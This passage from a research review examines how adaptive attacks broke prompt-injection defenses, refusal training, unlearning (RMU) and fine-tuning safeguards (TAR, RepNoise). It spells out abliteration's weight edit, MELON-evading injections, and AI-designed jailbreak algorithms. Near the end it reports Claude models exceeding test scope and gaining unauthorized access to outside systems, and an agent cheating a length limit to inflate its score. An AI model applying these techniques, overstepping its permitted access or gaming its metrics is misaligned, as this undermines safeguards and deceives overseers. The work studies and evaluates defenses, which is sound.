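- *Gradient.* The researchers used GCG against only one defense, because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.
- *Reinforcement learning.* An attacker model read the method section of the defense's paper and got five tries per session at the defended system. Training then adjusted its weights to favor what had scored well.
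- *Search.* A language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts and another model scored the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries.
- *People.* More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the best result of any automated attack on each defense. Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as email and travel booking, and a program checks whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted. For defenses added to an existing agent, the figures are for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

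| Family | Defense | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds an instruction optimized to block jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions found in data | 100% |
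| Training | MetaSecAlign | Does the same for agents | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | A separate classifier screens the text | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | The same | 94% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | The same, as a commercial service | 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | The same, trained to raise fewer false alarms | 71% |
| Secret | Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Always bypassed |
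| Secret | MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 89% |

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request and is meant to keep the model working on it. The successful injections presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to take before it could carry out that request, so repeating the request did not stop them.

MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2 percent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the search raised it to 96 percent. Nasr and colleagues compared the training-based defenses with early adversarial training, which also trained on attacks prepared in advance and, unlike Mądry's version, did not hold up.

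The filters had the same problem as the detectors of 2017. Many successful injections read like routine office notices, and a filter that rejected them would also reject genuine notices. PIGuard resisted the injections best, but the agent completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74 percent without it.

MELON runs the agent a second time, hidden from the attacker, with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarize what the agent has read. If the agent still takes the same action, the text must have caused it. On another model, Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about the second run. When the researchers gave the attacker model the details, it soon wrote injections designed to have no effect if the agent was only summarizing, and success rose to 95 percent. The defense had in effect relied on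 a secret that was the same for everyone and easy to work out, so it would not count as a key under Kerckhoffs's principle.

The choice of underlying model sometimes mattered more than the defense. AgentDojo's standard fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, while the search succeeded 75 percent of the time. Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate to 47 percent and PIGuard reduced it to 49. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break these combinations too, but they didn't test this. Spotlighting's near-zero score on the fixed attacks also depended heavily on the model. With Spotlighting, the attack worked 1 percent of the time on a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it worked 28 percent of the time with Spotlighting and 30 percent without.

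### The crowd and the program

People had rarely attacked image classifiers by hand because PGD was so much better at it. Against language models, however, people did better than programs. On 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both had attempted, the automated search succeeded on 69 percent, while the human participants together succeeded on all of them.

The comparison favors the people because a combination counted as broken if any one of up to several hundred participants broke it, while the search had only one run at each. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON reduced the share of submissions that worked from 11.1 percent to 0.4 percent, but people still broke it.

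The success of a prompt injection is usually as easy to check as that of an image attack, because a program can test whether, for example, the agent sent the email. Even so, human judges had to settle some appeals in the competition. For jailbreaks, a classifier usually decides whether a reply is harmful, and an attacker can fool that classifier too. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

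Some of the attackers had helped design or document the defenses. Chawin Sitawarin, who built the search attack, had co-designed StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff, who helped run the competition, had written the guide to Prompt Sandwiching that the study cites. David Wagner, who worked with Carlini on the breaks of 2016 to 2018, had helped design both StruQ and MetaSecAlign. The other designers do not appear to have published replies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which proposes a new defense, retested seven of the twelve with adaptive attacks and also found that good scores against fixed attacks did not carry over to adaptive ones.

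### "Worse than a decade ago"

Nasr and colleagues wrote that adaptive testing of language-model defenses was "strictly *worse*" than it had been in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. Designers either replayed a fixed list of old jailbreaks and injections or ran a general attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defense.

That is a fair description of the papers that used only fixed lists. Defensive distillation's designers had at least run attacks against the network they were defending, though only existing ones. Running unmodified GCG is about as good as that, and Data Sentinel's designers had tried some adaptive attacks of their own. The comparison with 2020 is more damning, because by then nearly every defense at the main conferences came with some adaptive test. But designers in 2020 could run PGD in minutes. Those working on language models had no strong attack that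 took little compute, and an attack's goal was harder to define than a wrong label.

Nasr and colleagues concluded that the work now has more in common with computer security than with research on adversarial examples. In computer security, experts find most attacks by hand, with help from programs, and tailor each one to its target. The years when a few lines of code could beat any human attacker were the exception. If they are right, designers can't meet their obligations by running a standard program. They asked designers to spend time attacking their own defenses by hand and to release versions that other people can easily try.

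Nasr and colleagues did get credit for their attacks, presenting the study at USENIX Security, a leading security conference.

### Claudini

Five months later, AI agents were improving the gradient attacks. For *Claudini*, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 more than 30 published attack algorithms, their results and access to a computing cluster. About 100 times in each run, the agent proposed a new algorithm, wrote the code, tested it under a fixed computing budget and studied the result. It designed the search procedure but did not write any jailbreaks itself.

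One experiment targeted an open model from OpenAI that screens messages for other systems. On 40 unseen requests about weapons of mass destruction, the agent's best algorithm got past the screen 80 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the best existing algorithm. In another experiment, the agent developed an algorithm by trying to make three unrelated models output random tokens. That algorithm then succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82 percent, even after automatic tuning. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, designed algorithms that were about as good.

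The agents mostly recombined published ideas. Claude reduced the loss in the practice task to 0.12 with the full library, but only to 2.12 when it started from GCG alone. Late in one run it began to cheat by lengthening the attack string beyond the limit and trying many random starting points. This improved its training score but not its results on new requests, so the cheating could be detected with the held-out test.

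Claude's best algorithm was derived from a method that starts with weighted blends of tokens and gradually forces each blend toward a single token. Its success suggests that the gradient is more useful in text than the comparison by Hofer and colleagues implies. They tested only GCG, which may use the gradient badly.

For models with public weights, this method restores much of what attackers had with PGD. Once someone has the algorithm, an attack on the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, which is well under an hour on one leading chip. But the attacker needs the weights, which the companies with the strongest models keep private. The method also searches for an input that forces a particular string of tokens. This suits attacks on a screening model that answers "safe" or "unsafe", but is less suited to attacks on an agent that must carry out several actions.

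*Claudini* proposes that surviving this kind of automated research should be the minimum requirement for a new defense. That is a sensible minimum, but designers could mistake it for a complete test, as SABRE's designers did with AutoAttack.

### Stronger attackers

Attackers without access to a model's weights can instead use language models to study a defense and write attacks against it. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, describes coding assistants that read a defense's code, found its hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote injections tailored to them. The assistants raised attack success against Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defense by up to 50 to 60 percent.

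By late 2026, injections that human attackers had written for a large public competition worked less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, as Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. That figure comes from replaying old attacks on new models, so it is a fixed test of the kind Nasr and colleagues had warned about.

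Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a stronger attacker from 16 agents in eight teams. The agents share notes, a ranking of the best attempts, and a total of 320 queries. In each of 100 scenarios, they try to make a target model take one harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor. Using harmless goals tests whether a model obeys planted text, separately from whether it recognizes danger, so the results may overstate how often a model would do something damaging.

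When its agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the swarm beat three leading open-weight models in 99 of the 100 scenarios. Argon itself, with Google's external safeguards turned off, resisted the swarm in 66. The attacker's ability mattered greatly. Within 150 queries, swarms running on three weaker Gemini models almost never succeeded against Argon, while a swarm running on Argon succeeded in 13 scenarios. A tester who had only the weaker attackers could have reported that Argon was almost perfectly robust.

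A student and a large company can run roughly the same attack with PGD, but a swarm's strength depends on the model running it. The companies with the best models can therefore test defenses more thoroughly than outsiders can. Outsiders also lack the attack code. Kurakin and colleagues found that almost nobody releases adaptive attackers, for fear of misuse, and the one they could reproduce succeeded in only 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. In the image work, researchers had usually lacked the defense's code instead.

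### Limiting what injected text can do

Some designers of new defenses now run adaptive tests, though often narrow ones. *MINE* (2026) removes suspicious passages from a document before a model reads it. Its designers used their knowledge of the method to write an attack that planted two passages at opposite ends of the document. The attack succeeded 4.8 percent of the time on one dataset and 23.2 percent on another, but it was only one attack plan, written by the designers themselves. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that adaptive testing of defenses for web-browsing agents is still "limited in scope".

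Other designers assume that the model will sometimes be fooled, so they limit the consequences. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that evolved its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Protecting secrets this way is easier than most defense tasks because the program can be given the exact secrets to look for.

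CaMeL, a design by a group that included Carlini and Tramèr, applies the idea to agents. The system plans its actions from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text. A conventional program then carries out the plan, labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, and checks every action against those labels. If a user asks for a summary of today's email, an instruction hidden in one message can spoil the summary but can't add a money transfer to the plan. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their study because most of the study's attacks were certain to fail against them.

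Like a certified defense, CaMeL protects regardless of the attacker's skill, but only against the harms it covers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares CaMeL with similar systems and lists the gaps. CaMeL doesn't try to prevent misleading summaries, and its designers showed that private data can leak through side channels, such as whether the program stops with an error. It completes 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and uses almost three times as many tokens.

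Narisetty and colleagues also attacked Progent, a system that checks each action against a list of permissions. A language model writes and updates the list, so their adaptive attack aimed its injections at that model. On a small open model, Progent had cut the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. An adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one is a warning sign, much like those from 2018. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company sells agent-security tools, acknowledge that the gentler wording of their injections may have made the agent less likely to obey them. Progent also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under the standard attack from 45 to 27 percent.

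The hardest tasks for all these systems require untrusted text to influence what the agent does. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar, the agent has to let the sender create a calendar entry. The usual safeguard is to ask the user to approve the action, but the attacker can deceive the user, and after enough requests the user stops reading them.

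## Which alignment methods can be broken in public

A developer who wants to stop an agent from sending money to a stranger can at least say what would count as failure. Many alignment methods come with broader claims, such as that a model no longer knows how to make a weapon, or that training has given it good aims. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini warned alignment researchers that such claims would be harder to check than anything his own field had attempted. He said he could tell in two days whether a defense for image classifiers worked, but he didn't think anyone could do this for a language-model defense.

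Carlini gave the talk after early June 2024, since it includes his attack on the fourth version of SABRE. His first reason was the attacker's objective. Someone attacking an image classifier wants a wrong label, but nobody can write a function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even that function wouldn't be enough, because the attacker needs one that rises gradually as the attack gets closer to working. The attacker would also have to search over words instead of pixel values. Someone asked whether text might be easier to defend, since it has far fewer possible inputs. Carlini agreed that it might, but said he would have no way of knowing whether anyone had succeeded in defending it.

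His remark now holds only in part. By October 2025, Nasr and colleagues had defeated most of the twelve language-model defenses they attacked. Experts can therefore show that such a defense fails, but they have no comparable way to show that one works. Carlini couldn't prove that an image defense works either, but when a well-understood search fails to break one, that is some evidence that it works.

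### The case against easy transfer

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2026) developed the warning into an ICML paper, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

"Harmful" is hard to define. Even people have difficulty judging whether a model's bomb instructions would work, unless they are experts. There is also no natural limit on what counts as an attack. If every prompt that leads to harmful text counts, then so does asking the model to repeat a harmful passage, which reveals nothing new.

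Without a limit on the attacker, designers can't train against the worst permitted change or prove anything about it, so they train on known attacks or add filters. Evaluators usually use another language model to judge the replies, which can inflate a defense's score. If a designer filters replies with a classifier similar to the judge, the two will miss the same harmful replies and the defense will score almost perfectly. Companies also update their hosted models without announcing it, so two groups that attack a model a month apart may be attacking different versions.

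Rando and colleagues set out four opposing views. One is that the problems seem harder only because researchers have finally taken on real security problems instead of simplified ones. Researchers could have invented a toy problem for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length, but they mostly chose not to.

Others think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images. A classifier must label a picture of guacamole "guacamole" but not a picture of a cat, whereas a language model should not explain how to build explosives in any context. Some designers therefore look for a direction in the model's internal activity that indicates bad behavior and suppress it everywhere. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions, and that detectors of the same kind failed for images.

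A third view is that layers of filters and some secrecy may reduce failures enough. The four accept that this approach has protected users, but object that it also prevents outsiders from testing the system rigorously. When others point out that newer models are harder to attack, the four answer that average behavior has improved but the worst case has barely changed.

They recommend that a paper state its purpose. They accept a vague definition of harm in a paper that exposes a real danger, but want a narrow, formal problem in one meant to advance understanding. The advice is sensible, but "not making any progress" is too strong, because researchers have tested some alignment methods much as they tested image defenses, and learned something definite. How well this works depends on the method.

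| Method | What stays fixed | What an attacker may do | What counts as a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Public weights; a hosted model can change | Write any prompt, and edit the weights if they are public | A reply that a judge considers harmful |
| Unlearning | Public weights | Disputed | The model shows the knowledge again without anyone teaching it |
| Safeguards against fine-tuning | Public weights | Fine-tune within stated settings | The harmful ability returns |
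| Audits with a planted objective | The weights of the prepared model | Hide an objective, within agreed rules | The model passes the audit |
| Training for good values | Usually nothing outsiders can obtain | No agreed limit | No agreed test |

### Refusal training

When a company publishes a model's weights, everyone can attack the same artifact, and refusal is then easy to remove. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested a method known as abliteration. It relies on an earlier finding that refusal depends largely on one direction in the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The attacker runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model, averages each layer's numbers for the two groups, and subtracts:

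r = normalize( average over harmful prompts − average over harmless prompts )

The attacker then edits a layer's weight matrices so that the layer can no longer write along r:

W′ = W (I − α r rᵀ)

With α = 1, the edit removes that component exactly. If r is (0.6, 0.8) and a layer would have written (2, 1), the component along r is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2r leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r.

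On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary refusal training, the attack raised the share of harmful replies from 5–13 percent to 85–97 percent across three sets of requests. It needs no gradient and no further training. However, it had 96 tries at each request, because Kuo and colleagues edited each of the model's 32 layers at three strengths and counted a request as answered if any of the edited versions answered it.

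It would be odd to say that someone has broken refusal training by changing the model's weights, because developers rarely claim that refusal will survive such changes. Their claims about prompts are more relevant, but seldom specify which prompts or how many attempts they cover. An attacker can show that a particular request gets through, and the developer can patch it, without the attack having refuted any claim the developer stated.

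### Unlearning

Unlearning methods have a more ambitious goal, which is to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that a jailbreak has nothing to extract. A leading method, RMU, trains the model to produce noise in its inner layers on dangerous topics and to process other topics as before.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested whether unlearning had removed the knowledge or only stopped the model from showing it. They used the model published by RMU's designers, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr, and a benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. For comparison, they also trained one model with another unlearning method, NPO, and one to refuse questions on the same topics. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions,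 in percent.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model scores 64.4) | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 texts about the removed topics | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Removing directions from the inner layers | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| An optimized prefix before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

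In the most telling test, a model unlearned with RMU was fine-tuned on ten harmless passages that did not contain the answers. Its accuracy rose to 61.6 percent, recovering 92 percent of what unlearning had removed. Ten such passages can't teach a model dangerous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

RMU, like some defenses against adversarial examples, withstood a standard gradient-based attack but not a modified one. Earlier evaluators had reported that GCG did not work on RMU. Łucki and colleagues explain that the noise RMU adds to the inner layers disrupts the standard version of GCG. They changed the loss and put the attack string before the question so that the topic would not trigger the noise. They optimized this prefix on only six questions, and it worked across the benchmark.

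These results undermine the claim that RMU erases knowledge, but whether they break RMU depends on its threat model, which even its critics describe differently. Łucki and colleagues write that RMU's designers assumed an attacker with only black-box access. *Position*, which shares two authors with the unlearning study, cites the same designers for the view that unlearning should stop any attacker, including one with access to the model's weights. Image-defense papers avoided this ambiguity by stating the attacker's perturbation budget and level of access.

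Another limitation of the measure is that a high score shows that knowledge survived, but not that an attacker can get usable instructions. Łucki and colleagues took the model's answer to be whichever of A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability. Some of their best prefixes restored accuracy on this measure while the model still wrote gibberish, and others produced fluent answers that were often wrong.

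NPO held up better than RMU under all four attacks in the table. RMU did better in a separate test of whether answers could be read directly from the model's inner layers, where its accuracy stayed close to guessing. NPO lowered the model's general knowledge score from 58 to 52 percent, while RMU lowered it by only one point.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Since a little fine-tuning undoes both refusal and unlearning, some designers train models to resist fine-tuning itself. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Rishub Tamirisa's group, introduced TAR, which starts with a form of unlearning and then simulates attacks during training:

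minimize over θ: E[ L( attack(θ) ) ]

θ stands for the weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated round of harmful fine-tuning, and L for how harmful the resulting model is. The average runs over a chosen collection of attacks. This resembles adversarial training, except that the attacker changes the weights instead of an image. Mądry and colleagues trained against an approximation of the *worst* change within a size limit, whereas TAR trains against the average of sampled attacks.

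The designers tested the biology version against 26 fine-tuning attacks and found it robust to a wide range of them. They acknowledged that its resistance varied when the attacker trained only a small set of added weights, a common technique that takes little compute.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then re-tested TAR and an earlier safeguard, RepNoise. They chose these two because the designers of both had stated a threat model and said what would count as failure. They used the designers' released models and code, and mostly kept to attacks that the designers claimed their safeguards could resist. This test is the closest of the alignment tests described here to the public breaking of image-classifier defenses.

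For RepNoise, their only change was to shuffle the fine-tuning data, which the original code presented in the same order every time, and run each attack five times. At two of the learning rates RepNoise's designers had tested, the most successful of the five runs made the model almost as harmful as one with no safeguard. The published results were accurate, but they came from a single run. If an attack works one time in three, a single run will fail about 67 percent of the time, but five runs will all fail only about 13 percent of the time.

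TAR failed in the same way. Its designers had reported that two of three fine-tuning attacks recovered none of the removed biology knowledge and that the third raised accuracy to about 45 percent. Over five runs each, all three attacks raised accuracy above 60 percent at least once, close to the original model's score.

Qi and colleagues then investigated why the attacks sometimes failed. TAR's gradients were enormous at the start of fine-tuning, so the first few steps changed the weights too much and wrecked the model. To make the first steps very small, they extended the warm-up, during which the step size gradually increases, from 30 steps to 100. They then let the step size shrink again after the warm-up. With these changes, the attack worked consistently. As with the exploding gradients of 2018, the safeguard had made the attacker's usual method unstable without removing what the attacker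 was looking for.

An earlier release of TAR failed without any attack. It scored about 25 percent when evaluators gave it bare questions, but over 45 percent when they put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. The designers found that the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities accidentally included many biology-related texts, and they released a second version without this weakness. That version often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense, and it scored 4.8 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4 percent for the original model.

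Later attackers avoided fine-tuning altogether. Kuo and colleagues tried abliteration on two safeguards, TAR and SEAM. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary text point in opposing directions, which means that fine-tuning the model toward harm also ruins its general ability. Abliteration doesn't follow the gradient for harmful text, so it avoids this damage. The share of harmful replies rose from 0–2 percent to 73–96 percent. Trying only ten versions of the edit, chosen in advance on separate prompts, worked nearly as well as trying all 96.

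TAR did better, but it is unclear by how much. For what they describe as the same search on the same set of requests, Kuo and colleagues report 33 percent success against TAR in one place and 77 percent in another. They had also trained their own copy of TAR to refuse harmful requests. According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's designers had claimed only marginal benefits for that use.

Abliteration was also outside the threat model for TAR, which covered only fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues reply that anyone holding the weights would try abliteration first because it takes less compute. They are right about real attackers, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the same case for testing changes to prompts and internal activity. Still, the result shows that TAR's claim was too narrow to be of much use, not that it was false. Kuo and colleagues propose adding abliteration to the training, which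 lowers the attacks' success by 10 to 20 percent in their own tests.

Designers could instead claim that a safeguard makes misuse expensive, much as a safe is rated by how many minutes it resists a burglar with common tools. So far the costs are low. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning used to test a later safeguard on a fairly small model cost about $200. Its author knew of no rigorous study of how that cost grows with model size.

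### Audits with a planted objective

Refusal and unlearning concern what a model will tell a malicious user. A developer may also worry that the model has an aim its training was never meant to give it. Ordinarily nobody can grade a search for such an aim, because nobody knows the right answer. In an auditing game the answer is known, because one team trains a model to pursue a hidden objective. Another team, which doesn't know the objective, examines the model and tries to name it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025.

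Planting a hidden objective in a model and asking auditors to find it restores several of the conditions that made public breaking possible. The makers can publish the model as a fixed artifact, the rules can state whether auditors see the weights, the training data or only the replies, and the makers can check the auditors' answer against the objective they planted. But the auditors are now the defenders, because the claim under test is that an audit would find a hidden objective. The attacker is whoever builds a model with a hidden objective that the audit misses. An audit that succeeds on one prepared model is therefore like a defense that has survived one attack.

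The games also need some models without planted objectives, because otherwise an auditor could raise the alarm every time and never miss one. Planted objectives also have to stand in for those that training produces by accident. A team chooses objectives that it can describe and knows how to teach, while accidental ones may be vaguer, appear only in some situations, or affect the model's behavior in ways nobody would think to look for. The games can therefore show that a method misses real objectives, but a method that finds every planted one might still miss accidental ones.

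### Attackers and accidents

When a method trains a model to have good values generally, there is no planted answer for attackers to find. Carlini argued for using attackers anyway, saying that he was not only worried about malicious users and that an attacker is a good way to estimate the true worst case. If an attacker can't make a model deceive its user, the model won't start doing so by chance, because the attacker could have used any input that would come up by chance.

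The logic of public breaking is sound for rare failures, which random testing tends to miss and a deliberate search can find. Rare failures matter because people use these models so much. If a model gives ten billion replies a month and behaves terribly in one out of every billion, it will behave terribly about ten times a month.

But the argument depends on the attacker being unable to succeed, and testers can observe only that attackers have failed so far. With image classifiers, such failures are fairly good evidence that an attacker cannot succeed, because gradient descent is a strong search method. They are much weaker evidence with language models.

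A further objection is that misaligned aims arise in training and need no hostile input. Carlini's argument still covers them in principle, since an attacker can submit ordinary requests. But in practice the attacker must create the situation in which the model would misbehave, and then notice the misbehavior. A model might behave well whenever it recognizes a test, or give subtly bad advice that no judge would flag. A search for prompts that produce an obviously harmful reply could miss both failures, even though neither is random.

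Models have recently crossed limits without anyone trying to make them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations.

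Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. All of these models were doing hacking exercises with their usual cyber safeguards off, so their behavior is weak evidence that training had given them bad aims. The incidents do show that a tester who looks only for hostile prompts can miss an important failure.

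Finding the four cases also required transcripts that outsiders don't have. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. While gathering material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, it discovered that it had missed some transcripts, and the fourth case was among them. A wider search then covered about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no other cases as serious.

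There is also reason to doubt that research on small perturbations helps alignment. Researchers limited changes to 8/255 of each pixel's range so that an altered truck would still be a truck. Rando and colleagues point out that no similar limit applies to a model that should never give certain replies, whatever the input. A classifier could score 100 percent under the 8/255 limit without researchers learning anything about how a model comes to have aims. Carlini conceded in his talk that nobody is going to alter pictures of cats so that a classifier labels them guacamole. He presented the image problem as a simple case that his field had failed to solve after some 9,000 papers.

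*Position* concludes that researchers who can't solve a narrow formal problem have little hope of solving the broader one. That doesn't quite follow, because the broader problem may allow solutions that the narrow one rules out. Carlini himself advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first, and CaMeL, which limits what a fooled agent can do, is one attempt at this. The skills researchers learned by attacking image models have carried over to alignment better than the specific problem they studied. For example, Qi's group recognized an unstable gradient in TAR, and Łucki's group saw that a failed GCG attack on RMU was little evidence of robustness.

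### When outsiders can't see the evidence

Companies argue in long reports that their most capable models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. No single reply from a model could refute "very unlikely", whereas anyone with the model can refute a claimed robust accuracy by counting its wrong answers on adversarial examples. If someone did discover severe misalignment, it would no longer be unknown, and the argument would move to how much harm it could do.

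Judging such a claim requires weighing all the evidence, which Anthropic asked METR to do. The best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. The reviewers gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

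They based this on the internal version of the report alone and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions before publication. But Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public version would therefore have judged the monitoring too favorably, however carefully they worked.

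METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also drew on an unredacted version. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a fuller account of what readers could not see, listing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic had let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

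These reviewers can examine claims that no public attack could settle, and their criticism of Anthropic suggests that the arrangement did not silence them. Readers still have to trust the reviewers, whereas anyone who doubted Carlini's attack on SABRE could download the code, change the sign of the step size and confirm that the accuracy fell.
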